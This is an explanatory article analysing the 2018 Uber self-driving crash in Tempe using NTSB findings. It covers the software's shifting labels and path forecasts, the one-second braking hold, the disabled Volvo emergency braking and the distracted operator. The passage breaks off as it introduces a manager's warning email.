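# The 2018 Uber self-driving fatality in Tempe, Arizona: was a rare hazard dismissed as a false positive?

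## What happened in Tempe, and how does a self-driving car decide what to brake for?

On the evening of Sunday, 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle that ATG had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), meaning the sensors, computers and software that do the driving. The ADS was in control, and its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A common explanation is that the software dismissed her as a false positive, a reported hazard that is not there. Whether that is right depends on what happened in the software stages between the sensors and the brakes, which most retellings leave out.

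### The crash and its aftermath

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the report, the Volvo was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop at 9:58 p.m. and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It came up Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the posted limit and the highest speed ATG allowed for testing in Tempe. The road was dry and the street lights were working. Herzberg was walking across from the central median, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet north. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, but a brick pattern in the ground there looked like a footpath.

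The operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when needed. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it, and her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. The ADS detected an emergency only in the last moments, and a rule in its software then held back the brakes for one second, leaving her to respond. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

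The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that ATG contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate ways to counter their automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (a blood test had found methamphetamine) and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

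The probable cause statement does not mention how the software handled Herzberg. The NTSB addressed that in its separate list of findings, where it concluded that ATG had not adequately managed the risks of its system's known limits, including its inability to classify a pedestrian crossing midblock and predict her path. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame when it determines a probable cause, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

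Only the operator faced criminal charges over the death. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Polk had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded not guilty to negligent homicide in 2020 (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). She later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the Tempe crash as a worked example and warns that an operator can become a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for outputs of a system that other people built.

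ATG stopped all road testing the day after the crash. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document behind the final report. Two years later Aurora, another self-driving developer, announced that it was acquiring ATG and that Uber was investing $400 million in Aurora.

### From sensor to brake

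When a car is parked at the kerb 60 metres ahead, a human driver sees it and drives past without noticing any steps in between. The Volvo's automated driving system (ADS) would do the same through a series of separate computations, each using the output of the one before.

A single lidar on the Volvo's roof sent out pulses of laser light and timed their reflections. Light travels the 60 metres to the parked car and back in 0.4 millionths of a second. Multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives the distance. The lidar had a range of over 100 metres, or about five seconds of driving at 45 mph. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, alternating between a narrow scan that reached up to 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65. Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, so darkness does not hamper them as it does a camera. The eleven cameras detected things the other sensors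 could not, such as the colour of a traffic light.

The software first turns these readings into a detection, which is a report that something is at a certain place. For the parked car, the detection might be a patch of laser reflections about two metres wide, rising from what should be flat road. The software now has the object's position and rough size but no label for it, and a single lidar snapshot cannot show whether it is moving.

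Tracking links successive detections into one object and works out its speed and direction. If the patch is at position x₁ at time t₁ and at position x₂ at time t₂, its velocity is (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁). For the parked car this is zero, once the software has allowed for the Volvo's own motion. The stored positions are the object's tracking history, and a longer history makes the speed estimate more accurate. If each measured position may be off by up to 10 centimetres either way, two measurements a tenth of a second apart could give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. The software could not then reliably distinguish a person standing still from one stepping into the road. With measurements one second apart, the error would be at most 0.2 metres per second.

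Classification gives an object one of four labels in ATG's software: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", for anything unknown. The software combined lidar, radar and camera data, giving some sensors priority over others and favouring recent observations. Our parked car gets the label "vehicle", which adds expectations that no measurement of a stationary object could supply, such as that it might pull out and, if it does, will probably follow a lane.

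Path prediction uses an object's label and tracking history to forecast where it will go. ATG's software gave most objects a goal typical of their class. For a vehicle in a travel lane, this was normally to follow the lane. The software combined the goal with the tracking history to generate several possible trajectories, which it updated with each new position. It would therefore predict that a car with a long history of standing at the kerb would stay there. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the Volvo's path. This is harmless if the object is a parked car, but much less safe if it is moving. When an object's label changed, the software also ignored its earlier positions in making a new forecast.

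Motion planning compares the forecasts with the Volvo's intended path. The ADS started with the route ATG had mapped in advance and revised that plan as objects appeared. The plan stays the same if the parked car is clear of the lane. If its rear corner juts out, the planner can shift the Volvo slightly sideways or slow it down, and most such changes are gentle.

Braking is the last step, and happens only if the plan requires it. The planner works from an object's label and predicted path, without rechecking the lidar data. If the object is predicted to stay out of the Volvo's way, the plan won't include braking for it, however clearly the lidar has detected it.

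### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive, or false alarm, is a reported hazard that is not there or does not matter. A false negative, or miss, is a real hazard that the system fails to report or act on. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, since a car tuned to brake less often for plastic bags may also fail to brake for a person.

Hypothetical software could score each object in the road from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be something the car must not hit, and brake whenever the score reaches a set threshold. A plastic bag filled with wind might score 0.45, and a person bending down to pick something up might score 0.40 because their outline is unusual. With a threshold of 0.50, the car brakes for neither, which is right for the bag but means it hits the person. With a threshold of 0.35, it brakes for both, so the person is safe, but the drivers behind have to brake hard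 because of a bag. A threshold of 0.42 is the worst of the three because the car brakes for the bag and hits the person.

No threshold gets both right, because the bag scores higher than the person. Across many bags and people, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, engineers have to improve the scores, either with better sensors or with software that distinguishes bags from people more reliably.

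A real ADS faces this trade-off at several stages, so "false positive" can mean different things. Reporting a radar echo off a metal drain cover as an obstacle is a false positive of detection. Labelling a bag "pedestrian" is a false positive of classification. The false alarms that worried ATG arose at a later stage. The NTSB describes them as cases in which the ADS identified a hazardous situation when none existed. That can happen even when the software has labelled every object correctly and is wrong only about where one of them is heading. Misses can also occur at different stages. A car can detect a person and track her all the way across a road but still miss the hazard if it predicts that she will stay out of its path.

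### What the public record consists of

Nearly everything publicly known about the Volvo's software comes from the NTSB's investigation. The agency issued its *Preliminary Report* in May 2018, with a notice that later work would supplement or correct it. Its early figures still circulate, including a first detection "about six seconds" before impact, which the final report puts at 5.6 seconds. The NTSB adopted the final report on 19 November 2019. The final report draws on a public docket of factual reports on particular subjects, including ATG's operations, the Volvo's mechanical condition and the onboard video. The *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software and agrees with the final report on almost everything. It contains a small error in the number of cameras, given as ten although the report's own list adds up to eleven.

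ATG was a party to the investigation, as were two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The NTSB lists three members of the group responsible for the *Vehicle Automation Report*: an NTSB investigator as chairman, a senior adviser from Volvo, and Noah Zych, ATG's chief of staff. Zych also belonged to the NTSB group that examined ATG's operations. ATG gave investigators a dataset from the driving system covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor information, from which they built their timeline of the last seconds.

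The investigators could check part of this material independently. The Volvo's factory-fitted control modules had also recorded the car's motion, and the NTSB found their data consistent with ATG's. But the factory collision-avoidance system, which could detect pedestrians, was switched off whenever the ADS was driving, so it provided no independent record of what was in the road. The labels and forecasts that the software gave Herzberg are known only from ATG's logs. Those logs reflect badly on the company, which is some reason to trust them. ATG's explanation of why it designed the software as it did warrants a little more caution, because it rests on the company's word.

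## What did the software make of the pedestrian in the last 5.6 seconds?

ATG's software gave Elaine Herzberg three different labels in the last 5.6 seconds, none of them "pedestrian". It also predicted her path several times, but never predicted that she would walk across the road. The NTSB reconstructed this from ATG's logs and published a table of every change in her label or predicted path. Each entry applies until the next one.

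| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the Volvo's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the Volvo's | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left through lane | No |
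| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the Volvo's own lane | Fully |

### Reading the log

At 5.6 seconds before impact, the Volvo was 350 feet (107 metres) from Herzberg and travelling at 44 mph. She was about 10 feet out from the median kerb, where the road widens for two left-turn lanes. Radar detected her first, and the software labelled her a vehicle and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object. According to the NTSB's final report, the software had no tracking history for this object and could not determine its velocity.

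The software classified her as "other" for a full second, and ATG's rules treated "other" objects as stationary. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it reclassified her as a vehicle, disregarded her earlier positions and again predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had classified her as a vehicle for long enough to change its prediction, and it now expected her to continue along the left through lane. Herzberg had just entered that lane, and the Volvo was 243 feet away in the right through lane.

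Over the next second or so, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". The log seems to hold about ten data points a second, so each label could have lasted only a few tenths of a second. Every switch reset the forecast to "stationary", and whenever the "vehicle" label persisted, the forecast returned to "along the left lane".

The software's most accurate classification was "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, since the pedestrian was pushing one. It forecast that she would remain stationary for one data point, then changed the forecast to travel along the left lane. It kept that forecast for a second while she walked towards the Volvo's lane.

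At 1.5 seconds the software classified her as "other" again, and she was now partly in the Volvo's lane. The motion planner responded to her for the first time, by planning to steer around her to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the plan took the Volvo towards where she was heading. At 1.2 seconds the software labelled her a bicycle again and placed her fully in the Volvo's path. Steering around her was no longer possible. The software detected an emergency based on her current position, and its one-second hold on braking began. Its last forecast of her path was still wrong, because it had her travelling along the lane instead of across it.

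The Volvo slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph during these seconds because its planned route turned right at the next junction, not because the software was reacting to the pedestrian. The software made the plan to slow for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact.

The full log shows that the software classified the pedestrian as a "bicycle" for more than a second, then went back to "other" when she was only about 28 metres away. The NTSB's preliminary report had given a simpler sequence of unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle, which made the classification appear to improve steadily.

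### Why the forecasts kept failing

In Herzberg's case both ingredients of a forecast, her tracking history and her goal, let the software down.

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it disregarded her tracking history. The NTSB reports no reason from ATG for this rule, but it may have been meant for cases where the tracker mistakes two separate objects for one. If a label changes from car to bicycle because the tracker has confused the two, the car's past positions would make the forecast for the bicycle less accurate. But when there is only one object, the rule discards useful information about its movement. Objects that are hard to classify change labels more often, so the software has less history for predicting their paths.

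Soon after the first press accounts of the log, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin pointed out in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019) that if the software restarts an object's trajectory at every relabelling, it has no reliable trajectory for an object whose label keeps switching. It therefore cannot apply the rule that anything on a collision course is a hazard, whatever it is, even though that rule requires only a few seconds of past positions and no label.

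The software's assumptions about her goal did not help either. It expected bicycles, like vehicles, to follow their lane, and it assigned no goal to "other" objects. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software might still use their observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians.

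Of the four labels, only "pedestrian" gave the software a realistic chance of predicting Herzberg's path correctly, and only if the label lasted. If the software had alternated between "pedestrian" and "other", as it did between "vehicle" and "other", it would have discarded the record of her movement at each switch and had no goal to use instead. Correctly recognizing that she had a bicycle might not have helped much. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* faults the software for not predicting her goal as that of "a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist", which suggests that the software made no more allowance for cyclists crossing midblock than for people on foot. The final report dropped the mention of cyclists.

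ATG expected people to cross midblock. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them while the cars were driving themselves. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. But the company had not included crossing midblock among the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian.

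### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the lost history mattered. The NTSB gives the width of the road and its lanes and some of Herzberg's positions, so the assumed figures can be close to the real ones. The Volvo's lane lay about 10.2 to 14.3 metres from the median kerb. The calculation assumes that Herzberg was 3.0 metres from the kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and walked straight across at a steady 1.7 metres per second.

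The lidar first detects the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact, when she is 3.7 metres out. One second later she is 5.4 metres out, so she is crossing the road at (5.4 − 3.7) / 1.0 = 1.7 metres per second. The Volvo will reach her line of travel in another 4.2 seconds. A straight-line forecast puts her at 5.4 + (1.7 × 4.2) = 12.5 metres by then, close to the middle of the Volvo's lane. The conflict is therefore predictable while the Volvo is still about 80 metres away.

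The second forecast uses the same positions but erases her history whenever the label changes. At each change, the software has only one position and cannot calculate her speed, so it predicts that she will stay where she is. The table compares the two forecasts of where she will be when the Volvo arrives.

| Seconds before impact | New label | Her position (metres from median kerb) | Straight-line forecast | Forecast after a reset |
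|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | 3.7 | No speed yet | 3.7 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | 5.4 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | 8.1 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | Other | 10.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | 10.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 |

With resets, the forecast first puts her in the Volvo's lane 1.2 seconds before impact, three seconds later than the straight-line forecast does. At 1.5 seconds she is just short of the lane and the front of the bicycle is over the lane line, which fits the word "partly" in the log.

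Measurement error does not change the result at 4.2 seconds. An error of up to 10 centimetres in each position would put that forecast out by about 0.9 metres, so she would still end up between 11.6 and 13.4 metres, well inside the lane. With only a tenth of a second of history, the same error could put a forecast 2.5 seconds ahead out by about 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. The software had roughly that much history at 2.5 seconds, one data point after it relabelled her a bicycle, so there was good reason for it to rely on the goal.

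But the resets don't explain everything. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up a useful history. In the example, Herzberg moves 1.9 metres in that time, nearly half the width of the lane, and all of it is sideways. A cyclist following the lane would have moved several metres forwards and hardly at all to the side. Yet the forecast stayed "along the left lane" throughout, so the goal apparently outweighed the motion the lidar recorded. The software also labelled her "other" without interruption from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, but it treated such objects as stationary, which made her history useless. If ATG had removed only the resets, the software might still have predicted that she would turn and follow the lane. After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and added midblock crossing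 as a possible goal.

A straight-line forecast would also wrongly predict a collision with someone who walks up to the edge of the lane and stops there to let the car pass.

### Did the missing crosswalk affect her label?

The NTSB's final report gives an ambiguous reason why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes both the missing label and the wrong forecasts to her crossing "at a location without a crosswalk" and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. Taken literally, this means the classifier used location as an input, so it would have labelled the same person a pedestrian at a crosswalk and something else 380 feet away from one.

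Many readers concluded that the software could not recognize a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes being near a crosswalk as "a feature the model used to classify pedestrians in the road". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car "could not recognize all pedestrians". The best evidence for this reading is a sentence from an unnamed NTSB document, quoted by McCausland (2019) in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*. According to that sentence, the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk", which is hard to read any other way. However, the sentence does not appear in the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the NTSB's most detailed account of the software.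 Fortune (2019) quoted the vaguer wording that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is compatible with either reading.

The NTSB's description of the design suggests that the software could classify people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In that description, crosswalks affected the goal the software assigned to a pedestrian, not the label. The software might predict a midblock crossing for people it kept classifying as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, a provision that would be pointless if it could never apply that label there. In the final report's analysis, the NTSB writes that the software "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. In the same passage, the NTSB attributes the missing label to the difficulty any automated driving system has in identifying objects, and does not mention the crosswalk.

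The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains an earlier version of the disputed sentence. It says the software never classified her as a pedestrian "or predicted correctly her goal", and the passage goes on to explain which objects have goals. The passage seems meant to explain the goal prediction, with the claim about her label included carelessly. It is also loose about the first label, which it gives as "other", while the table a page earlier begins with "vehicle".

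Accounts of the later repairs do not settle the matter. The final report describes a change to path prediction, which fits the reading about goals. But the NTSB's operations report mentions improvements to pedestrian and bicycle detection and a change "to include jaywalking as a variable", which could refer to almost any part of the software. McCausland reports that Uber told the NTSB it had added jaywalkers to the objects its software recognised. When the company replayed the crash data through ATG's later software, it labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but it would have done so whether ATG had improved a weak classifier or removed a restriction on location.

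Ladkin gave a third explanation, that the software lacked an object class for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and argued that a proper hazard analysis would have caught the omission. He relied on a press account from before the NTSB published its final report. The software's four labels did not include different kinds of pedestrian, and crossing midblock would have been a goal rather than a class, but his criticism applies equally well to a missing goal.

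The crosswalk probably affected the goal and not the label, though the quotation in McCausland leaves some doubt. The classifier may also have used location as one clue among several, without making it a strict condition. ATG could have tested this by replaying the recorded sensor data through the original software with a crosswalk added to the map where she crossed. If the label had changed to "pedestrian", that would have shown that location was an input. Neither NTSB report mentions such a test.

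If the classifier excluded pedestrians away from crosswalks, no sensor data could have produced the right label, and ATG's mistake was a rule that someone could have found by reading the design. If it did not, the software failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night, and the rules about crosswalks do not explain why. The bicycle may be part of the reason, because the pedestrian and bicycle together made a shape that was typical of neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist, but the published record cannot confirm this.

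### What the NTSB and ATG did not publish

The log gives the results of the software's calculations and very little of what went into them. The main gaps are these:

- ATG did not publish the scores behind the labels. A classifier typically scores each possible label and picks the highest. "Pedestrian" may have been a close second for most of the 5.6 seconds, or it may never have been in contention, and these would be quite different failures.
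- Nor did it publish the threshold for changing a label. If a slightly higher score was enough to replace "vehicle" with "other", then much of the switching between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds could have come from small fluctuations in the data. The NTSB does not give the number of switches either.
- The weighting of the sensors is known only in outline. The NTSB does not say which sensors the software favoured, and the table credits every label to radar or lidar and none to the cameras. In the video from the system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Whether the camera then had any part in the changes of label at 1.5 and 1.2 seconds is unclear.
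- There is no description of the training data, such as how many examples it contained of people pushing bicycles, or of pedestrians at night or away from crosswalks.
- The software generated several possible trajectories for each object, but the table lists one at a time. A path across the road could have been among the others, with too little weight to affect the Volvo's plan.
- Some of the rules are incomplete. The NTSB does not say how close to a crosswalk a pedestrian had to be to get a goal. It also does not explain why a newly labelled bicycle was "stationary" at 2.6 seconds but got a goal immediately at 1.2 seconds. The *Vehicle Automation Report* states that a newly labelled bicycle in a travel lane "is assigned" the goal of following it, which the final report softened to "could be assigned". A note to the table adds that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those it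 lists.

It is also uncertain how much of this the investigators saw. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the crash data ATG provided as a "data summary of relevant events", but the final report calls it a comprehensive dataset. When the investigators asked how the later software would have handled the crash, ATG ran the simulation itself and told them the result.

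## Why did the car hold back its brakes?

The Volvo held back its brakes because of a rule ATG had programmed, called action suppression. When the software found that only hard braking would prevent a collision, the rule blocked that braking for one second. ATG said it was worried about false alarms. The rule was defensible only if an attentive person was ready to brake instead, and ATG had made that less likely in the months before the crash.

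### The rule, step by step

ATG limited the ADS's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the Volvo could achieve on that stretch of Mill Avenue. ATG also limited jerk, the rate at which braking changes, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s².

The NTSB reports that the software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would mean exceeding either limit. It then followed these steps:

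1. It suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator.
2. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over at any time.
3. If the hazard was still there and braking within the limits would avoid a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If braking within the limits would not avoid a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

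Suppose something blocks the lane while the car is travelling at 44 mph. The car needs about 41 metres to stop within both limits. If the software recognises the obstacle 42 metres away, there is no emergency, and the car brakes at once and stops in time. If the software recognises it 40 metres away, it delays braking for a second, during which the car covers 20 metres. The car still cannot stop within the limits, so it sounds the alert and slows gently until it hits the obstacle.

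Step 3 can rarely have applied. An emergency was defined as a situation that needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second without braking would usually increase the amount needed. The car would brake hard after the hold only if the danger had eased, for example because the vehicle ahead had sped up. The NTSB does not state this explicitly, but it follows from the definition.

The NTSB's preliminary and final reports describe the rule differently, but for a hazard that did not go away, the two descriptions amount to nearly the same thing. In the preliminary report, Uber explained that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving. The final report instead describes a one-second hold.

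### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first placed Herzberg fully in the Volvo's path, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from her. To stop before reaching her, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² immediately. That exceeded ATG's braking limit, and the jerk limit also ruled out braking that hard so suddenly. The software detected an emergency and began holding back the brakes.

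The log contains no evidence that the hazard became less certain during that second. When the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still labelled Herzberg a bicycle and placed her fully in the Volvo's path. The car was less than 4 metres away, travelling at 40.5 mph. Braking within ATG's limits could no longer avoid the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The NTSB could not tell from the data whether the car had begun to carry out that plan when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

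The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, therefore became responsible for handling the emergency without any signal from the car. She was still looking down when the hold began and looked up about 0.2 seconds later, well before the alert sounded.

An alert at the start of the hold would probably not have helped the operator much. Earlier in the trip, she took three seconds to regain control after the ADS warned her that it was disengaging. But an earlier alert might have helped in other emergencies, and the NTSB gives no reason why Uber left it out. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, found the omission hard to explain even for a prototype with limited braking (Templeton, 2018, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*). One possible reason is that frequent false alerts would have taught operators to ignore them.

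### ATG's reason and the NTSB's judgement

ATG told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms might cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". This hold gave the software time to drop a false alarm, and ATG expected the operator to act if the danger was real. The hold began only after the software had recognised an emergency, so it is separate from the claim, leaked to the press in 2018, that the software dismissed Herzberg as a false positive.

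Templeton pointed out that braking hard for no reason is itself dangerous, because other drivers often follow too closely. ATG's records give this concern some support. Excluding the Tempe crash, they list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But the NTSB does not say how many of these 25 followed sudden braking, and drivers also rear-end cars waiting at traffic lights.

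The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system under development will make errors. But it thought the one-second hold had reduced safety by weakening a layer of protection, particularly because ATG had also decided that the car should not brake hard when this could only lessen an impact, not prevent it. Its formal finding cites the braking decision but not the hold.

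The false-alarm argument for holding back the brakes is much weaker after a second of checking, because a hazard that is still there is less likely to be a false alarm. In Tempe, the software had completed its check, and the car still did not brake hard.

After the crash, ATG shortened the hold in stages while it tested the effects, then removed it. The company also allowed hard braking to lessen an impact and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. ATG told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased as a result. This suggests the company could have managed without the hold, but the conditions were easier than in Tempe because the cars were running newer software at much lower speeds.

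### Pressure for a smoother ride

In November 2018, Business Insider reported another possible motive, citing seven unnamed current and former employees, as well as internal emails and other documents it had viewed.

According to one of those emails, a member of ATG's product team sent out a document in November 2017 that set a target of only one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Employees also told Business Insider that ATG's leaders were planning a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in about April 2018. They said the leaders feared he would cancel the programme and wanted to impress him.

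The target was demanding, judging by Uber's earlier record. Uber counted harsh braking and an uncomfortable driving style as bad experiences, according to leaked documents described in International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. In early 2017, these occurred on average once every 4.5 miles in one month and once every two miles in the next. At those rates, a single lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe loop would have included between two and six bad experiences. ATG had most of a year to improve, but one software developer still described the new target to Business Insider as "an awfully high bar".

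Two days after the product team's document, several ATG engineers announced in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that emergency manoeuvres were risky if the operator was slow to take over and nearby drivers were not paying attention, and concluded that it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

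The engineers wrote the email before the crash, and its reasoning is close to what ATG later told the NTSB, so it is less likely that the company invented a safety reason afterwards. Business Insider does not mention a one-second hold, but the word "suppress" and the timing suggest that the email concerned the same rule or an early version of it.

The engineers were worried about what the car might do if the operator failed to take over in time, but if the hazard is real, that is also when suppressing the brakes is most dangerous. Their argument holds only if false alarms were much more common than real emergencies, or if operators could be relied on to catch the real ones.

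The evidence that ATG suppressed braking for passenger comfort is weaker. It consists mainly of the two-day gap and the views of unnamed employees, one of whom pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Business Insider cites no document in which a manager told engineers to suppress emergency braking for that reason. Both motives may have played a part, since needless hard braking is both dangerous and unpleasant for passengers.

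Several employees also told Business Insider that the cars sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles. One engineer said that the software classified the shadows as moving objects and that the car might then stop or call for remote assistance. An Uber spokesperson denied that the cars stopped for shadows, saying they stopped for actual branches in the road. A lidar should measure flat road where a shadow falls, so if the employees were right, the error probably began with the cameras. In both accounts, branches sometimes led the cars to stop, but the stops were false alarms only if shadows caused them.

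### Why Volvo's own emergency brakes were off

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system, City Safety, included automatic emergency braking (AEB). City Safety could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake by itself, even if braking would only reduce the force of a collision. Engaging ATG's software automatically switched City Safety off, and Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to set this up.

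Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two technical reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so one system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between the two systems if both sent braking commands.

By the time testing resumed, nine months after the crash, ATG had resolved these problems by moving its radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on how to set priorities between the two systems. City Safety then stayed on while ATG's software was driving. Federal safety standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so ATG had not violated them by switching it off. But the NTSB found that doing so without replacing the system's full capabilities had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

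Some early press accounts confused Uber's reason for disabling Volvo's braking system with its reason for ATG's own braking rule. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", but in the NTSB's preliminary report, that was Uber's reason for not letting its own software brake in an emergency. False alarms by ATG's software are no reason to switch off Volvo's separate system.

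### Relying on one operator

With both kinds of emergency braking restricted, the operator was the main safeguard. ATG required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, ready to take control.

When Vasquez joined ATG in June 2017, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other recorded events on a laptop and, according to the NTSB's operations report, called out road signs and watched for abnormal driving by the car. ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that merging the jobs let it put more test cars on the road.

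The NTSB found that merging the two operator roles gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could spot a hazard or remind the operator to pay attention. Operators now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October. If Business Insider's dates are right, the engineers turned off hard braking within weeks of that, so ATG came to depend more on its operators just after halving their number in each car.

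Video from inside the car shows that this gave little protection on the night of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes (34 percent) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the first lap. At 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time. In the three minutes or so before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

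Even before her last look down, then, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that she would be looking away when an emergency began.

ATG could have checked how its operators behaved, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video, and ATG said its spot checks usually followed a report of a possible infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash.

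Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. According to the NTSB's operations report, any physical use of a phone while operating a test car was meant to lead to dismissal, but ATG dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. ATG mostly checked operators whom someone had reported, so the true number of violators may have been higher.

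The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Research in fields such as aviation and air traffic control has found that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. The person watching an automated system therefore becomes a less reliable safeguard as the system improves.

The human-factors website Visual Expert agrees with most of this analysis but calls the conclusions "nothing short of astonishing", because the NTSB described how badly people perform in the role ATG gave Vasquez, yet named only her failure as the probable cause. The objection has some force, although the NTSB did list ATG's failures as contributing causes. Vasquez was also streaming a television programme, which is more than a lapse of attention, and the NTSB describes her 26.5-second look as deliberate. But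 her responsibility for that does not make ATG's reliance on her more reasonable, because a company that employs hundreds of operators has to expect some to break the rules, especially if it rarely checks.

### Robbie Miller's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, warned the company about its operators and its software. He emailed the head of ATG, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018. The Information, a technology news site, later published the 890-word email.

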